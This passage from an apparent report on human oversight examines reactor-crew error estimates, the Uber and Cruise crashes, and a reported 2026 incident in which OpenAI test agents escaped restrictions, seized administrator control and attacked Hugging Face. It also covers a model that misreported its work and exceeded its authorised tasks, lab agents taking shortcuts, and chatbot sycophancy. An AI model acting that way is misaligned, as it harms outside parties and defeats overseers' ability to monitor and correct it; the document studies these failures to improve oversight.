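With normal time but the same stress and complexity, the estimate would fall to 25%. Removing the stress but keeping the time pressure and complexity would lower it only to 50%. Giving operators more time therefore lowers the estimate more than calming them down, but this result is only as reliable as the multipliers behind it. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, acknowledge that the manual does not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. Some come from an older method and others from expert judgement.

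The rule for when to apply the correction can also make stress appear to reduce error. Barely adequate time and low experience together multiply the base rate by 100, giving an estimated failure probability of 100%. If the operator is also under high stress, a third factor is unfavourable, so the correction applies and the estimate drops to 67%.

### Testing the estimates on simulator crews

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared predictions from methods like SPAR-H with the performance of licensed operators in a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts received detailed descriptions of several simulated accidents and estimated how likely crews were to fail at each task. Two of the analyses used SPAR-H. The analysts did not know how the crews had performed, and the staff who assessed the crews did not know the predictions.

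The two types of accident were a broken tube in a steam generator and a loss of the steam generators' normal water supply. Each type had an easier and a harder version.

| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Find and isolate the broken steam generator | 0 of 14 |
| The same, with failed radiation indicators | 7 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling in time after losing the water supply | 0 of 10 |
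| The same, with several faults, including two of three water-level readings | 7 of 10 |

Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the analysts' estimates differed by up to about a hundredfold for the broken tube and by slightly more than tenfold for the lost water supply. As a group, the teams recognised that the hardest tasks were hard, but some gave them error rates that were far too low. Some had assumed that crews following a written procedure no longer needed to diagnose anything. Others described the difficulties correctly but did not raise their error rates to match. No method consistently produced cautious estimates, so a regulator could not rely on any one of them for a safe upper limit.

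The analysts were too pessimistic about recovery. All seven crews that missed the deadline for starting emergency cooling still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most teams of analysts had assumed that a first failure would make a second more likely, but the crews had received new information in the meantime.

Success could be misleading too. Of the three crews that started cooling in time despite the faulty readings, only one had noticed that the readings were wrong. The other two had let the reactor pressure rise until it triggered a different instruction to start cooling. If the researchers had counted only outcomes, they would have credited all three with a correct diagnosis.

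A sample of 14 crews is large enough to reveal a bad estimate for a hard task, but too small to test SPAR-H's base rates. All 14 crews would succeed about 87% of the time if the true error rate were 1%, and about 99% of the time if it were 0.1%, so a perfect record barely distinguishes the two rates.

In the Halden study, most methods had only one team, so a poor estimate could have come from either the method or the analysts. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) had several teams apply each method to crews at an American plant's simulator. This let them separate the two causes and identify parts of the methods that analysts apply differently, so a precise-looking figure such as 72% depends partly on who calculated it.

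*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes another method that the NRC has since developed. The method separates the chance that time runs out from the chance that people fail even with enough time. If the first is 20% and the second is 5%, the total chance of failure is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24%. The distinction is useful to an engineer with a 30-minute limit, because a longer limit would reduce only the first chance.

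### From control rooms to AI oversight

The simulator results suggest above all that people overseeing AI need information that is correct and easy to see. Every crew found the broken steam generator when the indicators worked, but only half did when some indicators failed. SPAR-H gives missing or misleading displays ten times the weight of extreme stress. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was on several consoles but not on the captain's main screens. A company that worries about stressed engineers should therefore first check whether the approval window shows what a script will do.

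In other respects, reactor crews and overseers of AI work under very different conditions. A broken steam-generator tube is a known hazard, and crews practise written procedures for it. The accident also develops slowly enough for people to follow. In the harder version of the Halden scenario, crews reached the step for lowering the reactor's pressure about 37 minutes after the tube broke. An AI agent can run hundreds of commands in that time, and may fail in a way that nobody has foreseen. Its overseers can practise stopping it and preserving its logs, but not a specific response to such a failure.

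The total risk also depends on how often operators face dangerous decisions. A reactor crew may never face a serious accident, so an error rate of 1% per accident adds little to the total risk. But if 200 developers each review 1,000 commands a week, 5 of which are dangerous, then at the same error rate they would together approve 10 dangerous commands every week.

Overseers of AI systems would probably make errors much more often than SPAR-H's base rate of 1% for diagnosis. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands. An analyst would have to multiply the base odds of an error by about 630 to reach that figure. Rating the display as misleading (×50), the testers as inexperienced (×10) and the task as moderately complex (×2) would give about 91%, but the analyst would be choosing the ratings to fit a known result. SPAR-H also has no factor for how rare a danger is.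 Control room operators usually get an alarm before they start their diagnosis, while a dangerous command looks like any other request.

An AI agent, unlike a faulty gauge in a reactor, can also give its overseer reasons to ignore other evidence. It can explain why a command is harmless, and the explanation may be wrong or, as Wei Dai feared, both wrong and very persuasive. The explanation is also not independent evidence, since it comes from the system that the overseer is supposed to check. Before the deadline, the overseer needs an independent source like Petrov's ground radar, such as a log that the agent cannot edit.

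SPAR-H barely covers motives. It estimates how often people who are trying to do their job will fail, and has no multiplier for an executive's desire to release a model quickly. Its closest factor to ethical readiness is work processes, which includes an organisation's safety culture.

No comparable table of error rates appears to exist for people who oversee AI. Companies could start building one more easily than nuclear engineers could, because slipping a harmless imitation of a dangerous command into a developer's work costs far less than running a reactor simulator. A company would need about 200 test commands on day shifts and 200 on night shifts, for example, to reliably detect that night work doubles the share of dangerous commands missed from 10% to 20%. A large company could run that many tests in weeks, but it would have to repeat them when a new model began to fail in different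 ways.

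## Incident reports from self-driving cars and an AI laboratory

Test commands can show how often an engineer misses a danger, but not how managers treat staff who warn them or how much a company tells regulators after an accident. Evidence on the last two comes mostly from real incidents. People had a chance to prevent harm or report it honestly before or after Uber's fatal test drive in 2018, Cruise's crash in 2023 and the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026, but they failed for different reasons.

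### Uber's test drive in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

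The car's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. When it calculated that a crash was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to avoid one. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to step in. But the system was not designed to alert the operator, according to an early NTSB report quoted by Connecticut Public (2018). The operator had been looking down for about five seconds before she looked up, about one second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

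An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to stop. At the car's speed of 45 mph (about 20 metres per second), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 59 metres to stop. The car covers that distance in three seconds, so the operator could have stopped if she had recognised the danger three seconds before the impact. The NTSB also concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

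Phone records showed that the operator's phone was streaming a television show. According to Connecticut Public, she had told investigators that she was monitoring the system's interface and that neither of her phones was in use before the crash. She had an obvious reason to deny using a phone, but the discrepancy also gives researchers reason to be cautious about overseers' own reports of how attentive they were.

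The NTSB ruled out fatigue, drugs and inexperience as factors, so a check of the operator's psychological readiness at the start of the shift would probably have found nothing wrong. Uber's rules forbade operators to use phones while the car was moving, so in Reason's terms she committed a violation, which caused her to miss the danger. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that seems to work. The two explanations are compatible, since few people would watch television while driving an ordinary car, but this one had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a fixed route.

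A camera in the car filmed the operator, but Uber rarely used such recordings to check whether operators followed its rules. It had also stopped sending a second operator in each car, and it switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

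After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The second operator may help less than expected, because pairs of students in Skitka's flight simulator missed as many events as students working alone. But those students had no shows to watch during the task, and a colleague in the next seat would at least discourage an operator from streaming one.

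Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminally charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. She had working brakes and full authority to use them, so much of the fault was hers. But she was the only person criminally punished, even though the NTSB had traced the crash partly to decisions by people who were not in the car.

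### Cruise's account of its October 2023 crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what its staff did next. The firm's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met city, state and federal officials the next day. Staff planned to play a video of the crash without explaining what it showed. In some meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging.

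The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a misunderstanding of what the company owed the government and the public. They did not find that the staff had set out to deceive anyone. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for a collision that the human driver had started. They made sure officials heard about that driver but left out what their own car did afterwards.

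Later legal settlements were harsher than the review, which Cruise had paid for. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator because its crash reports had omitted the dragging. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with an innocent misunderstanding. However, a company may admit an offence to avoid a trial, and the admission does not show what each of the 100 employees intended.

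The regulators were overseers too, but Cruise kept information from them. Cruise's staff had that information, and at least the senior ones had the authority to share it. They seem to have lacked the intention to inform the regulator even when the facts made Cruise look bad. The number of people who knew may have made silence easier, since each could assume that someone else would speak. Most of the Norwegian lieutenants who noticed people in the target area didn't warn their colleagues either, though they had far less time to think.

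California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. The chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Cruise might have lost the permits even if it had been open about the dragging, which was itself a serious safety failure, but hiding it gave regulators a second reason to act.

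### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

Uber's operator was inattentive, but OpenAI reported that several of its staff noticed and investigated what its agents were doing in the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The last column of the table is an interpretation of OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did | What seems to have been missing |
|---|---|---|---|
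| Late May | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Observed it, but testing continued | A clear duty to escalate |
| 27 June | Agents were using the message board to move through the internal network | Advised that the test need not stop | A rule about when to stop |
| 5–7 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Shut it down, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing | Information, because leaders did not know about the message board |
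| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data | Information about their own agents' role |
| 19–20 July | An alert led to evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | Nothing obvious |

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, about two weeks after the on-call staff's decision and more than six weeks after the first sighting. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, had less than four minutes to decide. Time pressure on any one decision therefore cannot explain why nobody stopped the agents in all those weeks.

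Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that one team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were getting onto the internet. On-call staff traced activity to the message board on 27 June, but on 5 July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the board or did not grasp its significance.

The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. The staff had investigated the alert and linked it to the right test, so they were paying attention. That test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, so activity that would be alarming elsewhere may have looked like an agent doing its assignment. It is also unclear how much authority the staff had. OpenAI wrote that they "advised" that there was no need to stop, and it later promised to clarify who may pause a test, which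 suggests that the rules had been vague.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that OpenAI had published none of its employees' reasoning. The NTSB had footage of the Uber operator's face, her phone records and a record of her activities over four days, which helped it rule out fatigue. OpenAI has published nothing similar about its on-call staff. Outsiders therefore cannot reconstruct how the alert looked to them, as Dekker recommends, and can only guess whether fatigue, stress or a lack of courage caused the decision.

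Hindsight also makes the alert look more distinctive than it may have seemed at the time. Suppose a needless pause in testing loses one day's work, and a break-in does as much harm as losing 500 days' work. Pausing would then be worthwhile if more than one such alert in 500 preceded a break-in that a pause would prevent. Staff who followed this rule could pause hundreds of tests needlessly. Staff who never paused would be right almost every time until the break-in, so a long record of harmless alerts is a poor defence of the decision not to pause.

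The decision to resume testing on 7 July may have mattered more. By then staff had much stronger evidence, and they had quickly taken the service offline and notified the company that made the software. But they treated the problem mainly as software weaknesses to repair. The agents were still ready to look for ways around their restrictions, and they were back on the internet on 8 July. A short pause on 27 June might have failed for the same reason. To prevent the attack, staff would have had to use the pause to find out why the agents were behaving this way.

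In its technical report, OpenAI conceded only that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post from the same day, the company wrote that these signals "should have" done so, and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. The second wording concedes more because it means that the company fell short of a standard, not just that another decision was possible.

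### From an alert to a decision

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with new safeguards to test whether better monitoring would have helped. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which is ample time to stop a test. But staff had also received an alert in June, two weeks before the attack, and the replay could not test how people would have responded to the new one.

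On 20 September, under the new arrangements, a research model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was in the most severe class, OpenAI's 30-minute rule called for a pause about two hours sooner, unless staff had shown the alert to be false. The delay could mean that the alert had a lower rating, that staff hesitated, or that they could not shut the run down quickly.

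OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the control works as described, it removes most of the technical delay, leaving mainly the time people take to give the order.

### Warnings from employees

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

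Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the newspaper that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security, had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

If the employees' account is accurate, the executives had the information and the authority to act on it, and gave the matter enough attention to reply, but were unwilling to let safety delay a release. This would be the clearest failure of intention in the OpenAI case, but the evidence has weaknesses. The employees spoke anonymously, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its reporters saw the emails in which the employees raised their concerns, but the account of the reply may rest partly on the employees' word.

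OpenAI's later findings support the substance of the employees' warning about a gap in monitoring. The company had systems that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it acknowledged that they did not run on the tests that led to the break-in.

It is less clear that the release schedule caused the break-in. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so a launch date does not directly explain why staff let its test continue. A deadline could still have left too few people or too little time to extend the monitoring. Such pressure lasts for months and affects what a company builds as well as individual decisions.

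The best-known older case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching because cold weather could stop rubber seals from working. NASA officials challenged the advice, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven astronauts died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that people had gradually come to accept damaged seals as earlier shuttles came back safely with them. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and rejected the idea that the managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

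Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where agents had broken rules for weeks without visible harm. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and how company officials knew but chose not to make it public. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. This explanation may be sincere, but Vaughan warned about this kind of reasoning, because each repeat of a behaviour makes the next seem less worth reporting. Unlike Cruise, OpenAI is not accused in this article of misleading a regulator, and it has since begun to publish regular reports on its models' misbehaviour.

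Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that employees had been raising security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The employees' main fear was that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's secrets, which is a different danger from agents breaking out. The complaints therefore support a general claim about OpenAI's priorities better than a claim that somebody foresaw the attack.

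People outside the company also met resistance. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. The New York Times reports that the chief information security officer called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. An employee who saw the first response might well hesitate to report a problem.

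None of this shows how OpenAI compares with other companies. Reporters look for ignored warnings after an accident, and most large companies probably have some. Judging the executives fairly would require knowing how many warnings they received, how many they acted on, and how many proved unfounded. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests, but there is no comparable public account of what their staff said beforehand.

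### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, so the company had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

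Here the decision-makers had test results, the authority to stop the release and a commercial reason not to. They stopped it, which is some evidence of ethical readiness. The evidence is weaker than it would have been in the spring, because OpenAI had since come under intense scrutiny. Axios had reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack. Another incident could have harmed the company more than a late release, so executives who cared only about its reputation might have made the same choice.

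Shelving the model may also have been easier because a release needs approval, so the people who want to proceed have to justify it. The on-call staff in June had to justify stopping a test that would otherwise have continued. The safety team could also compare the model's results with a required standard, while the employees' emails described a general weakness that might lead to harm. The same executives could therefore ignore a warning one year and shelve a model the next without any change in their values.

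OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an attempt to apply this approach at earlier stages. Models now need a safety review before they move from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company says its requirements slow releases. The change matters because the shelved release is little evidence of how well OpenAI supervises its research. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, but users would never have received the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

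*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection holds even if OpenAI's executives mean well, because they chose the standard, judged the results and would have profited from the release. The public therefore had to rely on their willingness to act against their own interests. A regulator with the power to block a release would reduce that reliance, but as Cruise's case shows, it would still need the company to report its test results honestly.

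## Surveys and field studies of people who oversee AI

Researchers have surveyed and interviewed people who check the work of AI systems, and have watched some of them do it. These studies show what oversight is like on ordinary days, while accident investigations cover the days when it failed. Most of the people studied are office workers, programmers and scientists who check what an AI tool has just produced for them. Few of them decide whether to stop a test or a release.

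### The survey on "AI brain fry"

For the Harvard Business Review article *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. They define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it at some point. These workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches. One finance director could no longer tell whether the work made sense and had to return to it the next day.

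*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) found that workers whose AI tasks required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. They also reported making more errors. *AI Brain Fry*, a newsletter article from The Work Forward, puts the increase at 39% for major errors, meaning those that affect safety or important outcomes. ITPro puts the rate of brain fry at 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders, so it may be more common among developers who approve commands than among executives who approve releases.

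"Oversight" has a broad meaning here. Rogelberg's example of work that needs a lot of oversight is reading and interpreting text written by a language model, as opposed to leaving administrative tasks to an agent. Many of the respondents were therefore checking drafts rather than guarding against dangerous actions.

The survey also cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people with demanding jobs may oversee more AI and also be more tired for other reasons. Suppose that fatigue averages 60 points in demanding jobs and 50 in other jobs, and that oversight has no effect on it. If 80% of people with heavy oversight duties have demanding jobs, but only 20% of people with light duties do, fatigue will average 58 points for those with heavy duties and 52 for those with light duties. This is a difference of about 12%, the same as in the survey.

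The question about brain fry has a similar problem. Respondents had to judge whether AI had caused their fatigue, and someone who slept badly and then spent the day with a chatbot may not know. The reports of errors are also hard to interpret. Tired people may make more errors, but careful people notice more of theirs, and people too exhausted to notice their errors will not report them. The groups were also fairly small. If all 1,488 respondents used AI, about 208 had experienced brain fry, and the 9-point gap in intentions to leave has a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 16 points.

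Studies that follow people over time can at least show whether AI use or strain came first. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a US technology company with 200 staff, led by a team at the University of California, Berkeley. AI tools increased employees' workload, and more burnout followed. This is better evidence that AI can add to strain, though a study of one company cannot show how its staff would have felt without the tools.

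AI does not always add to strain. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that workers in the brain fry survey who used AI to spend less time on routine tasks reported less burnout. An overseer might benefit from such help and still have too much AI output to check later the same day.

In the commentary *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth expects some overseers to have too much to check and others to be bored and approve nearly everything with little thought. The same person could have both problems on the same day, and a lighter workload would reduce the overload but might worsen the boredom. Hallsworth also suggests that professionals who resent an AI system for taking the interesting part of their job may start to object to its output out of boredom or ill will. This would increase their false-alarm rate without making them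 better at finding errors. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Hallsworth offers no data on how often this happens.

### Skipping checks and doing weak ones

*Looks Fine to Me*, the study in which people fixed fewer hidden defects after an uneventful task, began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. Some had done so on purpose, because the task was unimportant, they were in a hurry or the AI had done well so far. One said, "I know I am doing it. I know it is not good", and blamed a lack of discipline.

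Others had stopped checking without deciding to. One said that when they were very busy, they might not realise they had stopped thinking. Another noticed only when the AI cited an article that did not exist. The same person could skip checks deliberately on one task and unintentionally on the next. An employer who wants to prevent both needs different measures for each, since someone who skips checks on purpose already knows about the risk and may be right that it is small.

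The researchers then watched 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks (39%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
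| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, participants had done some extra checking. In one task, the agent's code for a customer's bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge did not necessarily reveal this. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the balance was not zero. A company that counts its engineers' checks would give credit for many that could not have found the problem.

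The participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks they failed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with each person's usual rating. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, almost one point more thorough on the task where they succeeded.

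Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish successful attempts from failures, and eye movements were not a reliable sign either. Employers therefore have little reason to think such devices can show whether an engineer is ready to review code. Time was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But fixing a defect also takes time, so the difference does not prove that slower checking was better.

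Skill in the programming language seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. One participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. Programmers might do better at work when the stakes are high, or worse when hidden defects are much rarer than one task in three.

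### Oversight in grading and in a biology laboratory

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve specialists in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants, in four groups of three, had 20 minutes to check the points awarded for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many still tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

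Participants felt better about more selective approaches. Some looked for the kinds of answer that the AI tended to grade too generously, and others focused on borderline cases, where a point might decide whether a student passed. Some chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two approaches direct attention to likely or important errors. The third may satisfy overseers without making their oversight effective, since an enjoyable test is no more likely than any other to contain an error.

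The participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to research on work design, which studies how the content and organisation of a job affect motivation. Motivation is relevant to fitting intentions because an overseer may start out wanting to protect students and gradually stop caring if the job seems pointless. Two workshop sessions are too short to show whether that happens.

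For *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a more demanding setting, a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there give agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks, like running an analysis or drawing a plot, and then examine the results and logs. In some cases, an agent seemed to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

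Other researchers must be able to accept the method behind a scientific result, even if the number looks correct. A phrase such as "removed outliers" can hide a decision about which measurements count as errors. According to Passi and Singh, a scientist who gives data cleaning like this to an agent delegates the judgement as well as the labour. To oversee the agent, the scientist has to reconstruct choices they would have made consciously if doing the work themselves.

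Unlike most overseers, the laboratory's staff were looking for failures, had designed the tasks themselves, and could study the logs afterwards without a deadline. They still found agents' mistakes hard to see, which suggests that rest and motivation alone would not make oversight reliable. But the staff were testing agents rather than depending on them to finish a project, so the fieldwork is weaker evidence of how scientists behave when they need a result under time pressure.

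### Moral and emotional strain

Some overseers have to look at disturbing material or take part in decisions that conflict with their values. Psychologists use the term "moral injury" for lasting distress after a person has committed, witnessed or failed to prevent something they believe is seriously wrong. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) discusses moral injury as a concern for people who direct drone swarms in disasters, but it is a review of other literature, and most measurements of moral injury come from older kinds of work.

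Military drone crews watch their targets for long periods and may see the results of a strike in detail. In 2014, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that 4.3% of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators surveyed had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). This was lower than the 10–18% they cited for personnel returning from deployment, but higher than the rate of under 1% in drone operators' medical records. Operators may hide symptoms from military doctors because a diagnosis can threaten their careers. An AI company could have the same problem if it asks engineers whether they are fit for duty and removes those who say no.

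Operators in the Air Force's surveys often blamed their strain on long hours, changing shifts and too few staff, so combat is not the only source of strain for these crews. AI laboratories are more likely to have these working conditions than anything like an air strike. In a 2013 study, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft, and found no significant difference in the rate of mental health problems after adjusting for factors such as age and previous deployments.

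Content moderators decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules, and may see child abuse or killings every day. Ruth Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 moderators and found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material more often reported more distress, as one would expect if the material caused it. In Kenya, a doctor diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing the company and one of its contractors. That figure is weak evidence of how common PTSD is among moderators in general, because people with severe symptoms have more reason to sue.

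People who make AI systems safer can face similar material. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had read and labelled graphic descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. Some said the work had scarred them. Red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful output before criminals do, may also have to write such material. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Sachin Pendse and colleagues argue that taking the role of an abuser or extremist creates mental health needs that employers have neglected. They draw on the experience of people in other jobs, including actors and war photographers, because there is little evidence on red-teamers themselves.

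These studies measure harm to workers, which matters whether or not it affects safety, but they do not measure how well distressed people do their jobs. A moderator who has become numb might miss violations, while one who is always on edge might remove harmless posts. Without hit rates and false-alarm rates, nobody can say which error is more common.

Most people who approve commands will never see such material, but they may worry about blame. Longo, like Passi and Singh, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure that others largely caused. The operator of Uber's test car partly fits the description. No study mentioned here measures whether the prospect of such blame makes overseers more careful or drives good people out of the job.

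### Loss of skill

Bainbridge warned that operators lose the skills they need to take over from a machine. The most direct recent evidence of this with AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for finding adenomas at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

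After the tool arrived, the doctors used it in some examinations and not in others.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the tool arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the tool arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They may have come to rely on the tool to direct their attention. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier and later periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. This could be because the tool only partly made up for their lost skill or because there were fewer adenomas to find.

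If the doctors did lose skill, this would matter for oversight because they still have to find what the tool misses. Not every lost skill matters for oversight. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. A developer can likewise forget the exact spelling of commands without becoming a worse overseer, as long as they still understand what the commands do.

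Some developers fear that using AI is eroding their skills. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* described their coding as "rusty" because they generated everything with AI. Hallsworth quotes an Anthropic employee who worried less about being unable to do tasks alone than about being unable to supervise AI safely. These remarks show that some people who know the tools well have this concern, but people can misjudge changes in their own ability, and neither remark was accompanied by a test of the speaker's skills.

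### Flattery and influence on judgement

A conversational AI system can also affect what its overseer believes. Chatbots often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In experiments reported in Science, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more.

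A similar effect could weaken oversight. Suppose an engineer tells an agent that deleting some old files should be safe and asks whether it agrees. If the agent tends to agree with users, its answer adds no evidence that the deletion is safe, but the engineer may feel more certain. But Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, and a claim about files is easier to check than a claim about who behaved badly in an argument.

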